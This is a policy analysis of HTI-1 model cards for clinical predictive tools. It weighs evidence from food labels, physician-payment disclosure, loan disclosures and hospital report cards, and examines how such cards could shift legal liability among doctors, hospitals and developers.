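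Manufacturers reformulated virtually all the yogurts that exceeded a limit but only 5% of the cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace sugar in yogurt, but sugar also gives cookies bulk, and they may crumble without it. In addition, 59% of spending went on types of food in which virtually every product had a warning or virtually none did, so the labels there gave shoppers little help in choosing between similar products. Model cards were similarly unhelpful for comparing products if most developers answered "not available" in the same field.

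Other studies also found that companies reformulated their products, though the changes were not always large. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* reports that the share of Chilean products exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% by early 2017. The same law restricted marketing, so the labels may not have caused the whole drop. After Mexico introduced front-of-package warnings, added sugar in sweetened drinks fell by 0.7 grams per 100 milliliters, according to *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods*.

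### Why trans fat was a favorable case

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. Most of it in modern diets comes from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil, which manufacturers liked because it was cheap and made food last longer. In July 2003 the FDA published a rule requiring nutrition panels to list trans fat from January 2006. According to *Changes in fat contents of US snack foods*, the agency expected the labels to prevent 240 to 480 deaths a year within three years and counted on manufacturers reformulating margarine. ONC's savings forecast for HTI-1, by contrast, depended on hospitals choosing better tools and using them more.

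*Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) tracked 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, manufacturers had reduced it in 178 of them, and the average had fallen from 1.9 grams to 0.9. The USDA Economic Research Service found that average trans fat in new bakery products also fell, from 0.49 grams per serving in 2005 to 0.13 in 2010.

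The label required every manufacturer to report one quantity, in grams per serving, and less was always better. A shopper could compare two boxes of crackers in seconds. Outsiders could also check the number in a laboratory. Otite and colleagues did this for three products that listed zero grams and found an average of 0.3 grams.

Companies could also replace the oil with others. Rahkovsky, Martinez and Kuchler (2012), in *New Food Choices Free of Trans Fats Better Align U.S. Diets*, explain that other oils cost more and could spoil the taste, but companies could still sell the same doughnut. The replacements do not seem to have brought new harms, since new products without trans fat were also likely to contain less saturated fat, sodium and calories. Companies could also profit from advertising the change, since products labeled free of trans fat on the front of the package were more likely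 to succeed in stores than other products without it.

Trans fat also fell for reasons other than the label. From 2005, the federal government advised Americans to eat as little trans fat as possible, the news media covered its dangers, and some local governments restricted its use. None of the trans fat studies compared labeled food with similar unlabeled food, so they cannot show how much of the fall the label caused.

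Even here, companies responded to the wording of the rule. The FDA let them print "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram of trans fat. Half of the 146 products that got below that limit still contained partially hydrogenated oil. Products that stayed above it averaged 1.9 grams in both 2007 and 2011, so on average companies changed these products very little. Average trans fat across the study fell by 30% in the first year and by only 3% in the last.

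### Which source attributes are like trans fat

A predictive tool's accuracy has no equivalent of grams per serving, because HTI-1 let each developer choose its own measure. The entries that were easiest to compare say less about whether the tool works:

| Entry on the card | Could a hospital compare two developers' answers? | How a developer could make the entry look better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in outside data | Only if they chose the same measure and tested similar patients | Retrain the model, or report a more flattering measure |
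| Fairness in outside data | Only if they chose the same measure and the same patient groups | Retrain the model, or compare fewer groups |
| Whether an outside test took place | Yes | Pay for a test |
| Whether the tool uses race as an input | Yes | Remove race |
| How often the developer updates the tool | Mostly | Promise more updates |
| Out-of-scope uses | Not on any scale | Shorten the list |

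Race as an input is the closest match to a food additive. An algorithm either uses it or doesn't, and a developer can take it out without rebuilding the rest of the product. But removing race may leave the bias in place, unlike removing trans fat, which removes the harm.

The entry on outside testing may be the most promising. A developer can fill it in only by having the tool tested, and must then disclose the resulting figures. HTI-1 weakened this incentive by accepting "not available" as an answer.

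Accuracy is more like the sugar in a cookie, because the developer has no cheap substitute. Improving it may require data from more hospitals and retraining. Chile's experience suggests that a fixed limit would have given developers a stronger reason to improve accuracy, but it would also have encouraged them to aim for the limit. Suppose a regulator required a warning on every sepsis alert that catches fewer than 60% of cases. In the community hospitals on the invented card, the alert catches 30 of 60 cases and raises 141 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The developer could avoid the warning without changing the model by lowering the alert threshold until it caught 36 cases. If specificity fell from 85% to 78% as a result, false alarms would rise to 207. A rule that limited both missed cases and false alarms would be harder to satisfy this way.

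Developers also had less to lose from disclosure than cereal makers did. Shoppers could choose a box without a warning from the same shelf, whereas many predictive tools come with a hospital's record system.

### Whether any developer changed a tool

The audits, interviews and public comments on HTI-1 described above include no example of a developer improving or withdrawing a predictive tool because it had to publish a card. The closest example is Epic's revision of its sepsis model, but Epic made that change before the cards were due, after outsiders had published poor results for the model.

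Some developers may have improved a poor model by retraining it before filling in its card, and they had no reason to announce the change. Food researchers could detect changes themselves, because anyone can read a package in a store and read it again a year later. Outsiders could not make the same comparison with HTI-1 cards.

A large health system could still see which figures changed if it saved its cards in January 2025 and saves them again before the requirement ends. It would have to compare the same measure on both cards, because otherwise a developer that replaced a poor sensitivity with a flattering area under the curve would appear to have improved its tool. Withdrawals would be harder to interpret, because companies drop products for many reasons. Otite and colleagues found 360 products with trans fat in 2007, and manufacturers had discontinued 90 of them by 2011. The researchers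 left those 90 out of their main analysis for that reason.

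## Field studies of financial disclosure and hospital report cards

Some mandates disclose facts about the people and institutions that make decisions, whereas food labels describe a product, and its manufacturer can change the recipe to improve the figures. American drug companies have to report what they pay each doctor, and New York and Pennsylvania have published death rates after heart surgery. Borrowing decisions are less like hospital decisions, but lenders' disclosures allow a comparison of two ways of presenting the cost of a debt.

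### Drug companies' payments to doctors

Drug companies buy American doctors meals, cover their travel and hire them to give talks. Lawmakers suspect that this leads doctors to prescribe expensive brands, and they hoped that publishing the payments would make doctors more reluctant to take the money or more careful about what they prescribed. Maine and West Virginia passed disclosure laws in 2004. Psychiatric News reported in 2012 that Genevieve Pham-Kanter and her colleagues had compared prescriptions for antidepressants and for statins, which lower cholesterol, in these two states with those in similar states that had no such law. In Maine, brand-name prescriptions fell by 0.8% to 5.3% relative to New Hampshire and Rhode Island, a drop the researchers called negligible. They found no significant change in West Virginia.

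Both laws were weak. According to *Early sunshine laws show little effect on prescribing* (O'Reilly, 2012), Maine released its data only to people who asked in writing, and patients in West Virginia could not see what their own doctor had received. Doctors in either state therefore had little reason to expect that anyone would notice what they received.

Massachusetts went further in 2009. According to *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025), companies had to report every payment of $50 or more with the recipient's name, the state put the reports in a public database, and a deliberate violation could cost $5,000. Two studies found that prescribing fell, but by very different amounts. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in Massachusetts border counties with doctors just across the state line. Medical Xpress (2020) put the falls in brand-name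 prescriptions at 46% to 54% for statins, 50% to 56% for antidepressants and 31% to 32% for antipsychotics. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared about 2,700 doctors at Massachusetts teaching hospitals with nearly 2,600 in four other states and found a fall of about 4%. The samples differ, but the law is unlikely to have halved brand-name prescribing near the border while barely affecting it at teaching hospitals, so the larger figures should be treated with caution.

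Chao and Larkin found that the fall began before Massachusetts released any data. Patients and hospital managers could not have reacted to the payments by then, so some doctors must have changed their behavior because they expected publication. This is good evidence for the anticipation theory, but the doctors were protecting their own reputations, and the effect may differ for software developers protecting a product's.

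UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that the decline came mainly from doctors who accepted little or nothing from companies, while those who received the most showed no significant change. Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers grouped the doctors. They seem to have used payments accepted after the law, in which case a doctor who gave up company lunches because of the law would count as someone who accepted little.

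Massachusetts also banned gifts, so publication may not account for the whole effect. Cheng and colleagues cite King and Bearman, who found that gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did.

Congress extended disclosure to the whole country. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the government published them on a website called Open Payments in September 2014. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) tracked $100 million that the makers of 16 diabetes brands paid to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Publication did not significantly change the average monthly payment. Payments may have risen for the more expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed more. But doctors and companies had known for a year that the payments would be published. If they adjusted early, as doctors did in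 Massachusetts, a study of the publication date would miss most of the effect.

In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighboring states that did not. Their comparison started in 2012, before companies had to record payments. After the national law, about 890 fewer doctors a year in an average neighboring state accepted meals from four large drug companies. Travel payments, which go to fewer doctors but are much larger, did not change significantly.

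The 2025 paper by the same researchers concludes that only strict laws work. Its main evidence is that travel payments in Maryland fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts when the national law took effect, which suggests that Massachusetts's strict law had already reduced payments there. Minnesota and Maine had weak laws, but the same method gives falls of 51% and 46% in the states paired with them. The researchers call the effects of the weak laws negligible because these two estimates have wider margins of error and are not statistically significant. Their figures therefore do not show that the strict law did more than the weak ones.

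In 2021 the national Sunshine Act began to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) used records on 1.25 million clinicians to estimate the effect. The generic share of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions was an estimated 0.23 percentage points higher, relative to doctors', than earlier trends implied. The researchers judged this too small to matter clinically. The share was already about 85%, so there was limited room for improvement.

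### Two ways to show what a debt costs

Since February 2010, the CARD Act of 2009 has required American credit card statements to show how long a customer would take to clear the balance by making only the minimum payment, and what that would cost in total. Statements must also show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, and the total cost of paying that way. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the effect of these disclosures with data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks, using small business cards, which the law did not cover, as the comparison.

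The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. The researchers could not tell whether these customers had previously paid less or more. Someone who used to pay off a balance within a year and switched to the suggested amount would have ended up paying more interest. To find the largest possible saving, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that all of them had previously paid nothing:

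*0.4% of accounts × $24 saved per account ÷ $1,251 average balance × $744 billion owed ≈ $57 million a year*

The same law barred banks from charging customers for going over their credit limit unless the customers had agreed in advance, and it capped late fees. These limits saved borrowers about $11.9 billion a year, roughly 200 times the maximum possible savings from the disclosure, and banks did not raise interest charges to compensate.

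A payday loan is a small advance, about $350 on average, due on the borrower's next payday. It typically costs $15 to $17 per $100, and many borrowers pay the fee repeatedly to extend the loan. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) had 77 stores of a national chain hand borrowers their cash in envelopes that varied at random by store and day. One version compared the loan's annual interest rate, 443%, with the 16% on a credit card. Another compared the fees on a $300 loan, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, with the $2.50 to $15 the same debt would cost on a credit card. A third showed how often people typically renew a loan before repaying it, and a control group got the chain's usual envelope.

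Over roughly the next four months, borrowers in the control group took out a loan in 54% of pay periods. The dollar envelope reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. It also reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235, compared with reductions of $38 for the interest rate envelope and $28 for the renewals envelope. The three envelopes' effects on the chance of borrowing were not significantly different from one another, so the experiment is stronger evidence that short disclosures reduced borrowing than that dollar figures worked better than percentages.

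| | Credit card statement | Payday loan envelope with dollar fees |
|---|---|---|
| When the borrower saw it | Every month, after spending the money; many online customers had to open a separate document | Once, on the envelope that held the cash |
| Figures | Time and total cost at the minimum payment; monthly payment and total cost over 36 months | Total fees after two weeks, one month, two months and three months |
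| Comparison | Another way to repay the same debt | The same debt on a credit card |
| People studied | Customers at the eight largest banks | 1,441 volunteers, about a fifth of the borrowers asked |
| Effect | 0.4 points more accounts paid the suggested amount, from 5.3% | 5.9 points fewer pay periods with a loan, from 54% |

Both disclosures were short, used dollars and contained a comparison, so those features cannot explain why one had a much larger effect than the other. Placement is a more likely reason. Payday borrowers had to handle the envelope to take their cash, whereas Agarwal and colleagues did not know which customers had seen the figures on their statements. They also noted that laboratory experiments on similar statements had produced larger effects.

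The payday envelope also corrected a mistake. When Bertrand and Morse later asked borrowers by phone what three months of fees would come to, most of those who gave a figure named the fee for a single pay period. Hospitals could make the same mistake about false alarms, each of which seems minor. If a hospital matched the community hospitals on the invented sepsis card, the alert would raise 141 false alarms per 1,000 ward patients. With 10,000 ward patients and 10 minutes of a nurse's time for each false alarm, that comes to 235 hours a year. None of the 31 source attributes required an annual total like this.

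The envelope result is still a best case for a mandate, because the researchers wrote the text and the lender agreed to hand it out. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a law blog commentary, pointed out that the experiment held the lender's behavior fixed, which seriously limits what it can predict. A lender under a legal order could reassure customers at the counter or hide the figures among other print. HTI-1, by contrast, relied on developers to write cards about their own products.

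### Hospitals that saw their results published

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that reroutes blood around blocked heart arteries. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national Medicare data to study the effects on heart patients in the two states. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but doctors and hospitals also began choosing patients to protect their ratings. The researchers concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run, because they raised spending on care and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients.

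A surgeon can improve her published death rate without operating any better. Suppose she operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. Her death rate is 2.8%. If she turns away ten of the sicker patients, it falls to 2.0%. Report cards usually adjust for how ill the patients were, which removes much of this advantage. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that the adjustment formula leaves out, and she can still gain by refusing patients whose risk it underestimates.

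Publicity seems to cause hospitals both to select patients and to improve their care. Healthcare Economist (2012), a blog that reviewed this study and a later one, reported that hospitals did both when the results were public. A hospital has less reason to do either when only it sees its results.

A study in Wisconsin tested whether publishing hospital ratings leads hospitals to try to improve quality. In autumn 2001 an employers' purchasing cooperative in Madison published QualityCounts, a report rating 24 hospitals on deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse. The report came with the local newspaper, and employers mailed it to their workers. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own results or no report. They surveyed the hospitals nine months later (*Does Publicizing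 Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, 2003) and checked the results again after two years (*Hospital Performance Reports*, 2005).

| | Public report | Confidential report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts to improve maternity care after nine months, out of 7 listed | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Efforts to improve heart care after nine months, out of 4 listed | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
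| Hospitals with poor maternity ratings at the start | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Share of those still rated poor two years later | 1 of 8 | Two thirds | Almost two thirds |

Hospitals with poor ratings expected the public report to damage their image but not their market share. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and, consistent with that expectation, found no shift away from low-rated hospitals. Concern about reputation was enough to prompt hospitals to act. This differs from the feedback loop in *Full Disclosure*, in which a restaurant owner reacts to losing diners.

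Staff at the worst-rated public hospitals were the most critical of the report's validity, but those hospitals still improved. Complaints from the organizations that a mandate exposes are therefore a poor guide to whether it works. ONC relied heavily on such complaints when it argued for removing the model cards.

The Wisconsin evidence has two weaknesses. The cooperative's 24 hospitals were in the public group because of their location, not by random assignment, although they resembled the others in size and earlier performance. An analysis that adjusted for hospital size also found that confidential reports improved results about as much as public ones, but that finding depended on one large hospital in the public group that got worse. When that hospital was excluded, the public group improved most, followed by the confidential group.

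Other places had less success. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven communities with similar report cards and found that the resulting improvements varied greatly. Some cards achieved little because hospitals and employers fought over the goals, the methods and whether to publish at all.

### What would carry over to predictive tools

A report card shows the public how a hospital performs. Under HTI-1, developers disclosed information about their algorithms to hospitals, which chose the staff who could see it, and patients saw none of it. A hospital that ignored a worrying entry about its sepsis alert did not risk embarrassment in the local newspaper, so the pressure that worked in Wisconsin did not exist.

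The confidential reports are a closer match to HTI-1, and they had a weaker and less certain effect. Even these reports gave hospitals an outsider's figures on their own patients, whereas the cards mostly contained the developer's figures on patients elsewhere.

The Wisconsin result is most relevant to a rule that would require every hospital to publish which predictive tools it uses and how well each one works on its own patients. Hospitals would have to test their tools to comply, and poor results would be published under their names. The rule could work even if patients didn't choose hospitals based on their sepsis alerts.

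The rule would have to resemble QualityCounts in design as well as purpose, though. That report used simple symbols, ranked hospitals and reached people's homes. An outside company calculated the ratings from records the state already held. No state holds comparable records of which patients a sepsis alert flagged, so hospitals would have to supply their own figures. If they posted those figures in long documents on their websites, the result might be closer to that of Maine's payment law.

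Hospitals could also game such a rule, as surgeons did. On the invented card, the alert catches 30 of 60 sepsis cases at community hospitals, a sensitivity of 50%. Suppose 20 of those cases occur after surgery and the alert catches only five of them. A hospital that left surgical patients out of its test would report a sensitivity of 63% (25 of 40 cases), but its surgical patients would be no safer. It could also define sepsis more narrowly to exclude the borderline cases that the alert tends to miss.

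The consequences for patients would differ from those of the surgery report cards, where a patient whom a surgeon turns away may not get an operation. If a hospital switches off its alert on the surgical ward to protect its published figure, patients there lose a weak warning and nurses no longer get its false alarms. That could be the right decision, unless the alert was catching cases that staff would otherwise have missed.

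A hospital could avoid publishing a poor figure by giving up the tool, as some New York employers did with hiring software and many emergency doctors did with droperidol. A hospital that kept all its tools might focus on only a few. When Wisconsin later published measures of doctors' groups, the groups improved in many areas but said they could act on only some of the measures, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation.

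Publication by hospitals would also show how well developers' products perform, which the report cards did not do. Many hospitals use the same company's sepsis alert, so anyone could compare their results if the rule required one measure and one definition of sepsis. If the alert caught a third of cases in forty hospitals, the developer could not make it look better by choosing a more flattering measure. If it caught a third in some hospitals and two thirds in others, the hospitals with poor results would have reason to ask what the others had done differently.

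## Does disclosure shift legal liability to hospitals?

A card that nobody opens can still change who pays after an injury, even though it cannot change what the hospital does. Suppose a hospital runs the invented sepsis alert on every ward, including maternity, which the developer did not design it for. Two days after giving birth, a woman there develops sepsis. Her pulse and temperature rise overnight, but her score never reaches the alert threshold. The nurse is reassured by the lack of an alert, and the doctor orders antibiotics eight hours late. The woman survives with permanent kidney damage and sues the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

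In one version of her case, the hospital has a card that lists maternity patients as out of scope. In the other, it has no card, and the developer never mentioned the limit. State law would decide most of the case, so the answers vary by state.

### The doctor

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused her injury. For a doctor, the standard is roughly what other careful doctors in the specialty would have done. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software. They concluded that patients have trouble proving that a doctor should have distrusted a tool, partly because a tool can work well for one group of patients and badly for another.

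Without a card, the doctor can argue that he had no reason to think the alert was unreliable on his ward. He may still lose, because a jury could decide that the patient's pulse and temperature called for antibiotics whatever the software showed. The card weakens his defense only if he could have seen it. HTI-1 required access only for the users the hospital selected, so many doctors could truthfully say they had none. A hospital that opened its cards to all staff would have informed them better, but patients' lawyers could then have asked each of them about the cards.

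### The hospital

A hospital is usually liable for the mistakes of the nurses and doctors it employs. In many states it also owes patients a duty of its own, and breaching it is called corporate negligence. In Thompson v. Nason Hospital (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court divided that duty into four parts: safe and adequate facilities and equipment, competent doctors, oversight of everyone who practices medicine in the hospital, and adequate rules and policies. Running an alert on the wrong ward could breach the equipment or policy part of the duty. Mello and Guha describe a case in which patients accused an Atlanta hospital of harming them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

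A hospital is more exposed to liability if the alert replaced a better safeguard. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* uses a teaching case about a sepsis alert in a hospital where nurses used to screen patients at the start of every shift. If the maternity ward had dropped that kind of screening when it began using the alert, it would have lost the check most likely to catch this patient.

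Without a card, the woman has to show that the hospital should have learned of the limit some other way, by reading published studies, asking the developer or running a test. The AHA surveys could help her, because most hospitals that use predictive tools report testing at least a few of them for accuracy, and a hospital that tested none would look careless by comparison.

With a card, she has much less to prove against the hospital, because the limit was listed in the hospital's own software. Proving that nobody opened the card does little to help the hospital, since negligence also depends on what a careful hospital would have known. This is the best argument for the view that disclosure mainly shifts liability, because a card can affect decisions only if someone reads it, but a lawyer can use it either way.

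### The developer

A company generally must warn users about dangers that it knows of or has reason to know of and that are not obvious to them. Drug makers have a defense called the learned intermediary doctrine. They meet their duty by giving an adequate warning to the prescribing doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and chooses the drug.

A developer could argue that the hospital is its intermediary under the learned intermediary doctrine. The disclosure card would then prove both that the developer gave a warning and that the hospital knew of it. Courts have not settled whether the doctrine covers hospital software. It fits a sepsis alert poorly because the committee that approved the alert never examined the patient, and the doctor who did may never have seen the card.

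A federal appeals case about ordinary medical records software gives more reason to doubt that a card would be enough. In the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a surgeon at a Virginia hospital ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old whose gallbladder she had just removed. The order screen showed a start time of 4:34 that afternoon, but because she had picked "once" from a menu, the software set the start for 10:00 the next morning. That time appeared on a list she had to approve, but it was the last of 30 orders, and she could sign them all without scrolling down. Taylor stopped breathing the next morning and suffered brain damage. His grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer and sued Cerner, the software's developer, for $50 million.

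The trial court sided with Cerner. According to Yeary (2020), who wrote about the ruling on a blog about drug and device law, the judge attributed the alleged defect to the hospital's own choice of settings and treated the hospital as a sophisticated purchaser that Cerner could expect to understand the product. The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one and sent both the design claim and the failure-to-warn claim to trial. Four of its conclusions bear on model cards:

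- ONC had certified the software for "safety-enhanced design", but this did not protect Cerner. A patient can also rely on industry standards or on what users reasonably expect. A developer that complied with HTI-1 would therefore have had no automatic defense.
- One complaint from a doctor at another hospital in 2009 was enough for a jury to find that Cerner knew of the danger. A card that lists a limit is even better evidence of what its developer knew.
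- Cerner may have had to warn the surgeon as well as the hospital, because she used the software. A card that only a few administrators could open might not count as a warning to the staff on the maternity ward.
- Cerner could escape liability by blaming the hospital or its staff only if its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree". A hospital that ignored a card would become liable alongside the developer, and not necessarily in its place.

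The court also left Cerner free to argue at trial that the hospital knew as much about the danger as Cerner did. Cerner would have to prove this, and a card would help it do so.

The opinion is not binding precedent, and it held only that a jury could find against Cerner. But the court reached that conclusion even though the surgeon could have scrolled to the correct start time, much as a hospital could have found its sepsis alert's limits among 31 fields. A developer that wanted protection from liability would do better to show the exclusion to any administrator who tries to turn the alert on for a maternity ward, which would also be more likely to keep the alert off.

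### What drug labels have settled

Two Supreme Court decisions show when a federally regulated drug label protects the manufacturer from liability. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), a physician assistant had injected Diana Levine with a nausea drug by the riskier of two intravenous methods. The drug reached an artery, gangrene set in, and she lost her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not rule out the method. Evidence suggested that the assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth, the manufacturer. The jury awarded $7.4 million, from which the trial court subtracted the settlement. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand because FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without waiting for approval.

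PLIVA v. Mensing (2011) reached the opposite result. Two women who developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug sued its makers for inadequate warnings. Federal law required generic drugs to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so the makers could not strengthen the warnings on their own. The Court barred the suits, but acknowledged that the women could have sued if they had taken the brand-name drug.

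Model cards resembled the drug label in Wyeth v. Levine. Developers wrote them, chose the measures, and had to keep them current, and no federal rule stopped developers from adding warnings. A developer could hardly claim that HTI-1 had prevented it from mentioning maternity patients.

Levine's case also shows that a warning does not automatically move the blame to whoever ignored it. The assistant disregarded parts of the label, but the manufacturer, Wyeth, still paid because the label described a risk without telling clinicians to avoid the method. A card that listed maternity patients as out of scope would be firmer than Wyeth's label, and would protect its developer much more than a card that said only that accuracy "may vary between patient groups."

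### A screening program used on the wrong patient

The real case closest to the invented one, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, involved no model card. According to the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion, available on Justia, 29-year-old Joshua Sampson went to a clinic for heart tests in August 2015 because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic ran tests licensed from HeartWise and sent the company the results. HeartWise's software classed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. He died of an inherited heart condition that October.

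The cardiologist who testified for Sampson's widow said the program "is not built to screen somebody like Josh" and suited people in their fifties. He blamed the clinic for putting Sampson through the program at all and did not criticize HeartWise. In effect, he supplied a disclosure's out-of-scope entry after the fact.

The court rejected the widow's negligence claim against HeartWise. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) attributes this to a licensing agreement that left final medical decisions to the doctors. The court also found that she had no evidence that the software's rules were wrong or that HeartWise had entered the data incorrectly, and that her complaints about diagnosis and treatment fell under a state malpractice law that did not apply to HeartWise. It reinstated the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but only because they had never asked the trial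 judge to dismiss those claims.

The court did revive a fraud claim against HeartWise, because a jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go. The company's brochure promised a "comprehensive screening" and listed heart disease among the conditions it would help diagnose. A card might have helped HeartWise by stating which ages the program suited, but it could also have hurt the company by proving that it knew of a limit its advertising left out. The developer of the sepsis alert would face the same problem if its sales staff had told the hospital that the alert worked on every ward.

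### The federal nondiscrimination rule

One federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, puts duties directly on hospitals. The Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to the tools that guide care. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, prohibits hospitals from using such tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use any of these traits as an input and, since May 2025, to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

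HHS spelled out these duties after commenters described how hard it was to determine whether tools had discriminatory features, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. DLA Piper (2024) explains that HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, expected hospitals to learn from the cards ONC required whether a tool relied on these traits. The card had a field for a tool's demographic inputs, but the nondiscrimination rule also covers flowcharts, formulas and calculators, for which HTI-1 required no card.

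The invented alert uses age and sex, so the hospital would have to identify it and consider its risks. A clerk could identify it in a minute from a card, but without one the hospital would have to ask the developer. However, the duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, not its accuracy, so the hospital would not have to identify an alert that ignored sex and still failed on the maternity ward. The general ban on discrimination could still apply, though it is uncertain whether a missed case like this one would violate it.

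A card could also count against a hospital. HHS said in the rule's preamble that, when judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it might consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had given it information about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. Because a card would have helped the hospital comply, a failure would be harder to excuse.

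The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still included the rule in July 2026, and ONC cited it in October as a reason the cards were unnecessary. Enforcement is less certain. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the same 2024 regulation in a dispute over gender identity, and HHS has since announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it cannot and will not enforce those parts. In July 2026 HHS (2026) also ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations on Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race, color and national origin. Disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on one group without anyone intending it, which is how a badly trained algorithm would usually discriminate. The change took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit aging-care providers. It amended a different regulation, but it suggests that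 HHS would be slow to pursue a hospital whose alert unintentionally missed more cases among Black patients.

The two offices' reasoning was circular. The Office for Civil Rights relied on ONC's cards to help hospitals comply with the nondiscrimination rule, and ONC then cited that rule when it removed the cards.

### What the contract moves

Developers and hospitals also divide responsibility by contract. A disclaimer limits what the developer is responsible for, for instance by stating that its software does not replace clinical judgment. An indemnity clause commits one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. The contract does not bind the injured woman, who never signed it, but it can determine who ultimately pays. It can also influence whether a court thinks the developer had a duty to the patient at all, as it did in the case brought by Sampson's widow.

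Suppose a jury awards the woman $2 million in a state where each defendant pays its own share, and assigns the doctor 20% of the blame with or without a card. A card would raise the hospital's share from 30% to 60% and lower the developer's from 50% to 20%. These shares are invented. The table shows what the hospital would pay under three contracts.

| What the contract provides | Hospital pays, no card | Hospital pays, with card | Cost the card shifts to the hospital |
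|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about liability | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |
| Developer covers errors in the output; hospital covers misuse | $0 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Hospital reimburses the developer for anything over $100,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 |

The card matters most under the clause in the second row, which resembles the one Mello and Guha recommend. There, a card makes a missed case on the maternity ward look like misuse rather than an error in the output. Under the last contract, the hospital has already accepted nearly all the risk, so a card has little left to shift. The effect of disclosure on liability under HTI-1 therefore depended heavily on contracts that hospitals and developers rarely publish.

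Mello and Guha think hospitals can get better terms because many AI developers are competing for their business. That may be true for a large hospital system shopping for a standalone tool. It is less convincing for an independent hospital whose alert came with its record system, since the hospital would have to threaten to replace the whole record system to gain much leverage.

### Where doctors, developers and hospital lawyers want liability to fall

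Mello and Guha want policymakers to require developers to disclose how they trained their models and what tasks the models perform, because hospitals need those facts to use the tools safely. They also want contracts to require developers to explain how they validated a model and how a hospital should audit it. They do not treat these disclosures as a way for developers to avoid responsibility. Their review suggests that disclosure would also help patients in lawsuits, who often lose because they cannot identify a specific defect in the software. A developer's account of how it built and tested a model would give them somewhere to start looking.

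The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, wants to keep doctors from becoming the default defendants. In an AMA survey, doctors ranked a clear liability framework as their top regulatory priority (HIT Consultant, 2026). The association's autumn issue brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have so little control over how others build and install it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also criticizes indemnification clauses in developers' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

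In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended. Bettelheim and Owens report that it also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance, and wants hospitals held responsible when they require doctors to use a tool that causes harm. This proposal would need something like a card, because judging whether a doctor used a tool "as intended" requires a record of what the developer intended. It also might not protect the doctor on the maternity ward, because the alert wasn't intended for use there, even though the hospital chose the ward.

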